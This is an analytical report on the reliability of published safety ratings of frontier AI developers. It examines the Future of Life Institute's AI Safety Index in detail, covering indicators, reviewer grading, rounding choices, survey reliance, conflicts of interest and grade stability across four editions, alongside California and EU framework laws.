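# Reliability of published safety ratings of frontier AI developers

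## What safety ratings measure and what reliability requires

A safety rating of an AI developer is a published mark, usually a letter, a percentage or a rank, that compares companies by how they manage the dangers of the systems they build. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (called SpaceXAI since 2026) and a few others in the United States, China and Europe. Small nonprofits and university groups do most of the rating. The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, in which seven outside experts grade nine companies from A to F. SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores the safety policies that companies publish. Academics at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures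 how much developers disclose. AI Lab Watch, run by a single researcher, has scored companies on both their plans and their conduct.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which describes SaferAI's own method, lists the expected users of such ratings. Regulators can check whether a company's policies meet the law. Investors can judge their exposure, and businesses that build products on another company's model can see what liabilities they may inherit. Campaigners can use the ratings as evidence for stricter rules. The AI companies are also an audience, because a comparison can show that a competitor already does what a lagging company calls impractical.

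All these people depend on a rater because the developer holds most of the evidence. Anyone can try a released model, but only insiders see the bad test results, the security of the computers that store the model, or the argument before the decision to release it.

### Commitments, practice and outcomes

A rater can assess a company's commitments, its disclosed practice, or outcomes. Commitments are the promises it makes in policy documents. Disclosed practice includes test results, answers to a rater's questions, and model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Outcomes are incidents and harms, or their absence. SaferAI rates companies on their commitments. The AI Safety Index uses commitments, disclosed practice, and some benchmark results.

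A company's safety practices can be better or worse than its published commitments suggest. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its policy committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also concede that a company with strong internal controls and sparse documentation may score below one with weaker controls and better-written documents. In July 2026, after comparing leaders' public messages with commercial conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the Future of Life Institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Disclosures can also be unreliable because companies choose what to disclose. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

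Outcomes would be better evidence if there were more public data on them. The worst accidents are rare, and companies report many lesser ones to officials in confidence. Under California's law, for instance, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual summaries that start in 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated, so they can't be used to compare companies. Some incidents don't have to be reported at all. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that the law did not cover that year's OpenAI hack.

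### Safety frameworks and the laws that require them

Most ratings centre on the safety framework, a company's published policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models. A typical framework lists the dangers the company tests for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It sets the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, describes those safeguards, and specifies who decides on release. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The promise was voluntary at the time.

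California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can sue for the money.

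The statute lists what a framework must address but lets the company decide how strict to be, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws that also cover frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may soon go further. On November 18, 2026, its governor recommended state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but these proposals are not yet binding.

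The EU's AI Act places binding obligations on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show that a provider meets them, and companies that don't sign it must satisfy the Act another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework and must notify the AI Office, which enforces the Act for these models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the framework must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

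Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

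Once these laws require a company to have a framework, raters give less credit for having one and must judge companies by what their frameworks contain. But the European Code obliges signatories to publish only summaries, and those only "as necessary". Mistral signed the Code, yet the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index still urged it to publish a full framework. A rater who works from public documents cannot easily tell a company with no framework from one whose framework only the AI Office has read.

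### Four tests of reliability

Whether anyone should rely on a rating depends on four properties, and a rating can have some of them without the others.

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different judges' ratings of the same company match, whether the judges are two organisations or two reviewers on one panel. One common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) cite the usual thresholds in *Aggregate Confusion*, a study of ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance record. An alpha above 0.8 is preferable, and 0.667 is the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement is most informative when the judges work independently, because two reviewers who talk until they converge will agree whether or not they are right.

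A rating is stable if it changes little between editions when the company's conduct has not changed. Stability is hard to test because outsiders rarely know whether conduct changed, but they can check whether the rater changed its panel, scale or indicators (the individual items it assesses). If it did, some of the change in the rating probably comes from those changes.

A safety rating is valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure, which is actual safety. Validity matters most and is the hardest to establish, because there is no agreed independent measure of safety to compare the ratings with.

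Finally, a reliable rating must be robust to companies trying to raise their scores. A developer can raise its score by testing its models more carefully or by describing its existing tests at greater length, and a robust rating mainly rewards more careful testing. Berg and colleagues raise the same concern about tying executives' pay to a sustainability score, warning that managers may "hit the target" and "miss the point". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mostly for their reputation.

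A rating can have some of these properties and lack others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rater awards two points for each of 50 promises that a good framework should contain. The company Alder has made 40 of them and scores 80, while Birch has made 20 and scores 40. Any two careful readers will count the same promises, so their scores will agree almost perfectly. Neither company edits its document, so the next edition repeats the scores exactly. But Alder routinely skips the tests it promised, while Birch runs every test it promised and several more, so the rating puts the two companies in the wrong order. The rating is also easy to influence, because Alder's lawyers could raise its score to 90 by adding five of the missing promises in an afternoon.

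If judges disagree a great deal, their marks cannot track safety closely, because much of each mark is noise. If two equally good judges make independent errors and their marks correlate at 0.5, neither judge's marks can correlate with true safety at more than the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. Averaging the marks of seven such judges raises that limit to about 0.94, which is a decent argument for panels. But averaging does not reduce an error that all seven share, such as believing the same misleading document.

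### How two raters come to disagree

Berg and colleagues sort disagreement between raters into three kinds, and the scheme carries over well to AI.

Raters sometimes disagree because they assess different things. SaferAI, which assesses only companies' frameworks, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversed ranking to scope, since other raters also count research output and model cards.

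Weight disagreement occurs when raters assess the same things but give them different importance. For example, one rater might count whistleblower protection as a tenth of the overall score and another as a third.

Measurement disagreement occurs when raters look at the same thing and judge it differently. For example, if a company's framework says it "may consider" pausing development, one rater might score this as a partial commitment worth 25% and another as a moderate one worth 50%.

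Disagreements over weights, scope and measurement need to be distinguished because they call for different responses. Anyone with the underlying scores can resolve a disagreement over weights by recalculating the ratings with a single set of weights. Scope disagreement may need no remedy, provided users know which question each rater answered. Measurement disagreement is more troubling, since at least one of the raters is wrong about something they both claim to have measured. Berg and colleagues traced 56% of the divergence among six sustainability raters to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weights. They also found a halo effect, in which a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others. The proportions may be quite different for AI developers, but these findings are a reason not to assume that raters merely have different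 priorities.

A standard way to express how similarly two raters order the same companies is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. Rank the n companies under each rater, take the difference d between each company's two ranks, square the differences, add them up, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The result is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Add a third invented company, Cedar, and suppose the two raters disagree only about who comes first:

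| Company | Rank from rater 1 | Rank from rater 2 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Birch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Three companies allow only six possible orders, and three of those give 0.5 or better, so a rater who shuffled the names at random would reach this apparently moderate agreement half the time. With nine companies, swapping one pair of neighbours only lowers ρ to 0.98, so ρ is more informative, though nine is still a small number.

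The short formula is exact only when there are no ties, and letter grades often produce them. The usual practice is then to give tied companies their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks. A more basic limitation is that ranks discard the distances between scores. SaferAI's top two companies scored 34% and 33%, and swapping them would affect ρ exactly as much as swapping two neighbours twenty points apart. Two raters can also agree perfectly on the order while one passes every company and the other fails them all.

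### Why money raises the standard

Someone who reads that a company got a C can treat the grade with caution, look up the reasons for it, or compare it with another rater's. If a formula uses the grade to set a levy, rebate or insurance premium, or to apply a procurement rule, it does so without these checks, and each error in the grade means that somebody wrongly pays money or fails to receive it.

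A levy with rebates charges every developer a fee, such as a share of its revenue, and returns part of the money to those with better safety ratings. If the total amount for rebates is fixed, an undeserved rebate for one company leaves less for the others.

How precise a rating must be depends on how it is used. An insurer needs ratings that predict losses, so a stable but invalid rating would lead it to misprice its policies. A government buyer that accepts only suppliers above a certain grade needs accuracy mainly around the cutoff score. If the cutoff is 2.5 and a company deserves 2.45, an error of 0.1 in its favour would qualify it for the contract, while the same error against it would change nothing. A levy that varies continuously with the score has no such cutoff, but it depends on the distances between companies' scores, so a high rank correlation gives little assurance that the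 rating is accurate enough.

Money also gives companies more reason to work on raising their rating rather than improving safety, so a rating that was robust enough for newspaper readers may not stay robust once millions of dollars depend on it. Companies that lose out will want to see how reviewers reached their decision, and the Future of Life Institute keeps its individual reviewers' grades confidential. California has chosen a more limited role for the private auditors that another of its new laws, Senate Bill 813, will accredit. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that developers need not hire one, and that if someone later sues over harm, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. A court can therefore still discount an audit it doubts, as readers can with a rating.

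## The AI Safety Index: how evidence becomes a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, which makes 333 entries. Seven outside reviewers read the evidence and marked each company in six domains. The institute averaged their marks into 54 domain grades and then into an overall score for each company. The public can read the evidence and the averages, but not each reviewer's marks.

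### Companies, indicators and evidence

The institute looked for companies with the most capable models, and for companies that once had such models and still invest in building them. It used the April 11, 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It selected Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai; and the French company Mistral. DeepSeek had no model near the top of the leaderboard on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

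The indicators fall into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk (a structure borrowed from SaferAI) |
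| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, lobbying |

Because the domains count equally, an indicator tends to matter more in a domain with fewer indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four in Governance and Accountability would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing would make up 1/60.

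Staff at the institute gathered public material up to June 3, 2026, including model cards, company policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on April 20, with nearly half the questions about whistleblowing. They organised the evidence into grading sheets by company and indicator. The sheets also summarise relevant European, American and Chinese rules, as background rather than as grading criteria. The reviewers received the sheets on June 3, so the sheets don't cover events from later that summer.

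The entries are uneven. For xAI, the institute used Grok 4.1 to assess testing for dangerous abilities, Grok 4.2 for privacy and Grok 4.3 for benchmarks, so a single company grade covers several models. It had no benchmark results for Meta's current model. The benchmarks also rank companies differently. Alibaba Cloud has the best average on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, 0.98 out of 1, just ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. On a benchmark collection from the Center for AI Safety, where lower is better, Anthropic has the best score, 34.8, while Alibaba Cloud has 56.3.

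Some of the numbers also need interpretation. Google's Gemini model scored 0.00 on the social bias test, one of the five tests in HELM Safety. For a leading model, that looks more like a technical failure than a real result. The model's printed average of 0.87 is correct only if it excludes that test, which the institute does not mention. A reviewer has to weigh this alongside lawsuits over suicides, contracts with armed forces and the quality of watermarks before choosing one letter grade for Current Harms. The institute advises treating benchmark performance as a floor, since many real harms are hard to count or to attribute to a company.

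### How the reviewers mark

Six of the seven reviewers are academics, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded and runs the advocacy group Encode. The Future of Life Institute says all of them volunteered. Reviewers mark only the domains that match their expertise. In each one, they give every company a letter grade from A+ to F and can add a short justification.

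The index sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer may treat the lack of an independent audit as decisive while another gives more credit for extensive internal testing. The institute wants experts to use their judgement, but acknowledges that this discretion can make grading less consistent across reviewers and domains.

The institute gives reviewers a one-line description of each letter grade to keep their standards similar. The descriptions are absolute, so in principle every company could get an A or an F. Several are ambiguous because they combine two questions. In Risk Assessment, for example, an F means that a company has no credible assessment and that serious harm is uncontrolled. A company that barely tests its models, but whose models are too weak to do much damage, meets only the first condition. Two reviewers could therefore agree on all the facts and still give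 it different grades.

The arithmetic after that is simple. Each letter has a value on the American grade-point scale:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

A company's domain score D is the average of the marks from the reviewers who graded that domain, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores:

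Overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6

This method gives each reviewer more influence in domains with fewer reviewers. Each mark counts for 1/18 of a company's overall score if three reviewers mark the domain, and 1/36 if six do. The institute does not publish how many reviewers marked each domain.

It also makes comparisons between domains less reliable than comparisons between companies. Everyone who marks a domain marks all nine companies, so a severe reviewer lowers every company's grade. But if the more severe reviewers happen to mark Existential Safety, that domain will look worse than the others for reasons unrelated to the companies. The institute calls Existential Safety the weakest domain across the industry. The gap is wide enough that this is probably true, though severe reviewers may account for some of the gap.

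### The results

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
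| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Future of Life Institute does not explain how it converts a score back into a letter, but the overall grades in its table are consistent with rounding down to the nearest letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, earns a C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). The institute seems to round domain scores down too, since averaging the values of each company's domain letters gives a result 0.06 to 0.31 below its published overall score. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55.

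Rounding down affects the headlines. The institute reported that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed. If each company had received the nearest letter grade instead, Anthropic would have a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, and only Mistral would have failed.

The institute seems to have applied both rules in places. It gives OpenAI a C in its table and two-page summary, with an arrow marking a drop from the previous edition's C+. But in the text above the full report's table, it gives OpenAI a C+, the letter nearest to 2.28. The C is probably the intended grade.

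The text also states that no company scores above a C- in Existential Safety, although the best grade in the table is a D+. The statement is true, but a reader would assume that at least one company got a C-. A score between 1.5 and 1.7 would explain the discrepancy, since it becomes a D+ when rounded down and a C- when rounded to the nearest letter. Outsiders can't check this because the institute publishes domain results only as letters. The text also names OpenAI as the leader in Risk Assessment, where the top three companies all have a C+, so its lead must be based on unpublished numerical scores.

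### From evidence to a letter: Google DeepMind on governance

Google DeepMind's C- in Governance and Accountability shows how much an outsider can learn about how evidence became a grade. The domain has four indicators.

Under company structure, the institute recorded only that DeepMind is a for-profit company and part of Google. By contrast, a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a growing share of that company's board.

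The next indicator is how openly the company publishes its whistleblowing policy. The institute found no public policy for DeepMind, but it did find Google's code of conduct, which lists ways to report concerns and forbids retaliation. Google also described its policy further in the survey.

The third indicator is the quality of that policy, and here the institute's staff do some marking of their own before the reviewers see the evidence. They score 29 items from 0 to 10, give zero where they have no information, and average the items within five groups. For Google they relied on the survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies:

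| Group of items | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Protection from retaliation | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Investigation of reports | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Quality checks on the whole system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

Google thus scored about as well as the two companies with public policies, and it may deserve first place. The staff gave Google 10 on all four items in the AI safety group, so the group score should be 10 rather than 9. Recalculating from the individual items gives Google 5.8, ahead of Anthropic. The error is too small to have changed many reviewers' minds, and outsiders can find it only because the institute published the item scores.

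The last indicator is the company's record with employees who raise concerns. One entry describes an AI engineer who claims that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. Another entry is unrelated to AI safety. A sales employee claimed that Google made her redundant for reporting a manager who made sexual boasts to clients, and a judge dismissed her claims. The institute's policy is to leave weights to the reviewers, but in a rare exception it recommends giving evidence from the last two years twice the weight of older cases.

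The reviewers then assigned letter grades. A C means basic accountability mechanisms with limited clarity or inconsistent application, which fits this evidence. In comments the institute quotes, reviewers noted that DeepMind's record was not consistent with its policy and mentioned "retaliation complaints and employee dissent over military contracts". Their grades averaged C-. Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C, though their scores for policy quality were nearly the same as DeepMind's. The other three indicators must have accounted for most of the difference, but only the reviewers know how much weight they gave each one.

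The choice made little difference to Google DeepMind's overall grade. A grade of B in this domain, like Anthropic's, would have raised its score from 2.01 to between 2.18 and 2.28, which is still a C.

### Relying on what companies say

Five of the nine companies answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and they hold the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, so this doesn't prove that answering raises a grade. But Google's whistleblowing score shows that answers can help. Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which the institute assessed on their public statements alone, scored 0.5 out of 10 on the same items, either because their policies are poor or because they have decent policies that they haven't made public.

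The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. It cannot assess some important practices at all, such as spending on security to prevent model theft. For what companies do disclose, it "must assume official reports are truthful". Under one indicator, for example, it records that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into operation, based on Anthropic's own survey response.

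Honest answers can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the model had been broadly used inside the company. The institute highlighted this as a weakness and recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say when their outside tests took place, and got no such recommendation. OpenAI also reported that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. If companies learn that frank answers give reviewers more to criticise than vague ones, later surveys will become less informative.

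News reports offset some of this dependence. The institute used them for most of its entries on incidents, including some that the companies were unlikely to disclose themselves. However, journalists probably know less about what happens inside a Chinese developer than inside OpenAI. The institute found no public record of retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that staff have no complaints or that nobody has reported them.

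The institute also doesn't always make clear where survey answers came from. xAI did not respond this time, so staff scored its whistleblowing policy from its answers to the previous edition's survey, and labelled them as such. Alibaba Cloud did not return the survey either, but its entry in the sheet on incidents cites detailed survey answers about emergency drills and a round-the-clock duty roster. These answers may date from an earlier edition or belong to another company. A reviewer who accepted them would have credited Alibaba Cloud with preparations it may not have made.

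### Credit for signing and answering

Half of the ten indicators in Information Sharing concern whether a company has signed, submitted or endorsed something:

| Indicator | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Reporting under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Signing the EU Code of Practice | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral; xAI for the safety chapter only |
| Signing the 2024 Seoul commitments | All except Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek |
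| Answering the institute's own survey | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai |
| Endorsing the October 2025 superintelligence statement | Z.ai's chief executive; a few staff but no leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

There is a reasonable case for including such items, since a signature gives outsiders something to hold a company to, and reports under the G7 process are public and follow a common format. But companies can sign commitments without fulfilling them. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, and neither has published the promised framework. The institute explains that signing relevant commitments also earned companies without a framework some credit in the Safety Frameworks domain. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic.

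The survey indicator makes answering the survey count twice. A company's answers give the reviewers more evidence in several domains, and the company also earns credit in this domain for having answered. A company can fairly argue that declining to fill in a nonprofit's questionnaire is not a safety failing.

The superintelligence statement is an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute organised the letter, so it is assessing companies partly on whether they support one of its own campaigns, though it names no organiser in the grading sheet. Endorsing the letter is also a policy position, and a company could reject a ban while running excellent safety tests.

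The effect on the scores is small, but so are some of the gaps between companies. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators evenly, a company that went from an F to an A on the letter alone would raise its domain score by 0.4 and its overall score by about 0.07. Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B-, OpenAI 0.02 short of a C+ and xAI 0.05 short of a D-, so any of them could move up a grade that way. Z.ai is only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the letter, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Those two items could easily explain why Z.ai ranks higher, but nobody can tell whether they do without the reviewers' weights.

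### What the confidential marks conceal

Readers cannot calculate inter-rater agreement, for instance with Krippendorff's alpha, because the Future of Life Institute does not publish each reviewer's mark for each company. Nor does it publish a summary of how widely the marks vary. There may be good reasons to keep the marks private, since a reviewer who works with AI companies, or hopes to, can then mark more frankly. But the institute could publish the marks without names, or at least the highest and lowest in each domain.

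An average alone doesn't show how much reviewers disagree. Suppose three reviewers graded Google DeepMind on governance. Grades of C, C and D+ would average 1.77, which is a C-. Grades of B, C+ and F would also average 1.77, even though those reviewers would disagree much more about the company.

The published figures show that the reviewers disagreed in some cases. Mistral's overall score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 2. Its D- in Information Sharing accounts for less than 1 of that, since a D starts at 1.0, so the other five domains, all graded F, must add up to at least 0.95. Each of those five scored below 0.7, so at least two of them must have scored above 0. A domain would score 0 if every reviewer gave it an F, so a score between 0 and 0.7 is possible only if some reviewers gave an F and others gave something better. The disagreement may have been mild, such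 as one D- among several Fs.

The comments that the institute quotes also show reviewers interpreting the same lack of evidence differently. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where reviewers had almost no information, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation either.

One reviewer can change a company's overall grade when its score is near a grade boundary. If six reviewers mark a domain and one of them raises OpenAI's grade by a full letter, OpenAI's overall score rises by about 0.028, which is enough to turn its C into a C+.

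### A campaigning organisation as the rater

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and openly uses the Index for this purpose. It writes that the Index is meant to counterbalance commercial incentives by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Companies could reasonably object to being graded by an organisation with this aim, just as they would object to being graded by a competitor.

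The index's main safeguard is its outside panel. The institute says that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it leaves the domain grades to them. It also publishes the full grading sheets, with links to sources, and gives an address for corrections. Publishing the sheets is a safeguard because it lets readers find errors like the one in Google's whistleblowing score.

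The panel limits the institute's influence on the grades less than it seems to, because the institute decides most of what happens before and after the marking. Its staff chose the indicators, collected the evidence, scored the whistleblowing policies, picked the reviewers and selected which comments to quote. They also made Existential Safety one of six equally weighted domains, although the institute notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. This choice is defensible if one thinks existential risks matter most, but it lowers the scores of all the leading companies, and the reviewers cannot change it.

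The Future of Life Institute does not describe how it checked for conflicts of interest, or whether it considered anything besides financial ties. Some reviewers have public positions on matters they may be marking, but the institute does not disclose who marked which domain. David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the grading sheets list company leaders' signatures on it as evidence of openness about extreme risks. The institute's website also quotes Krueger calling the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Revanur's organisation advocates regulation of AI, and one indicator concerns how companies lobby on AI laws.

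Reviewers can hold strong opinions without being biased, and a panel with no views on these companies or on AI risk would probably lack expertise. The results also don't suggest that the institute rewards its allies. Z.ai, the only company whose chief executive signed the superintelligence letter, got a D-. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second, although several reviewers accuse them of racing towards AI that improves itself.

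If the institute's aims affect the grades, they are more likely to lower all of them than to favour one company, because a group campaigning to put pressure on an industry benefits when every company does badly. Equally harsh grading for every company would not change the ranking, but it could change which companies meet a required minimum grade.

The institute publishes the companies' survey answers but not their replies to the finished grades. Readers therefore cannot see which entries a company disputes or whether it has a good reason.

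## Four editions of the AI Safety Index: how stable the grades are

The Future of Life Institute has published its Index four times, most recently in July 2026. Anthropic has come first every time, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have always taken the next two places. The companies below them have moved much more, sometimes by over half a grade point between consecutive editions.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
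|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
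| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Eight companies appear in both of the last two editions, and the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.79. Nearly all of this apparent stability comes from the gap between the top three and the rest. For the other five companies the correlation is 0.1, so their order in December 2025 barely predicted their order seven months later.

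Changes in rank can also make changes in score look larger than they are. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in Winter 2025. Meta would have come fourth in 2026 even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both dropped below that.

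### Changes in the panel, the indicators and the scale

Only Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sneha Revanur and Tegan Maharaj have served on every review panel. Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh left after the first edition, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for Winter 2025. By Summer 2026 Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left and Robert Trager had joined. Reviewers mark only some of the domains, so the group marking a particular domain may have changed more than the full panel has.

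The December 2024 edition is the hardest to compare with the others. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) used several indicators that later editions dropped, such as carbon offsets and mission statements. It also lowered the transparency mark by one grade step for any company that did not engage with the survey. The institute told reviewers it would add a bonus for the two smaller companies, xAI and Zhipu AI, but then decided against it. It says the decision did not affect the ranking, which is true if the bonus was a third of a grade step, as in the grading sheet. If the bonus was a third of a point, as in the main text, Zhipu AI would have scored 1.44 and overtaken OpenAI.

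The indicators have changed less since then. In Winter 2025, the institute kept 31 of the 33 indicators from Summer 2025 and added four. In Summer 2026, it kept all 35 and added two, on safety incidents and military use.

Moving an indicator from one domain to another can change the marks as well. The indicator on lobbying belonged to Governance and Accountability only in Summer 2025. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute reports, reviewers gave it significant weight. They credited Anthropic and xAI's chief executive with supporting a Californian safety bill, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against regulation. In Winter 2025 the institute moved the indicator to Information Sharing, where it was one of ten indicators instead of one of five. The governance scores changed as one would expect:

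| Governance score | December 2024 | Summer 2025 (with lobbying) | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.42 | 3.70 | 2.82 |
| xAI | 0.57 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| OpenAI | 1.43 | 1.70 | 2.54 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Meta | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.28 |

The two companies credited for their lobbying got their highest governance grades in the one edition that counted lobbying towards governance, and the three marked down for it all rose once it was no longer counted there. Some of these changes reflect what the companies did. By Winter 2025 Google DeepMind had shared details of its whistleblowing policy, and OpenAI had completed a restructuring that one reviewer called "far better than expected". But Anthropic's governance score fell by almost a full grade in an edition where the Future of Life Institute praised it for improving its governance. Moving the lobbying indicator out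 of governance explains that drop better than anything Anthropic did.
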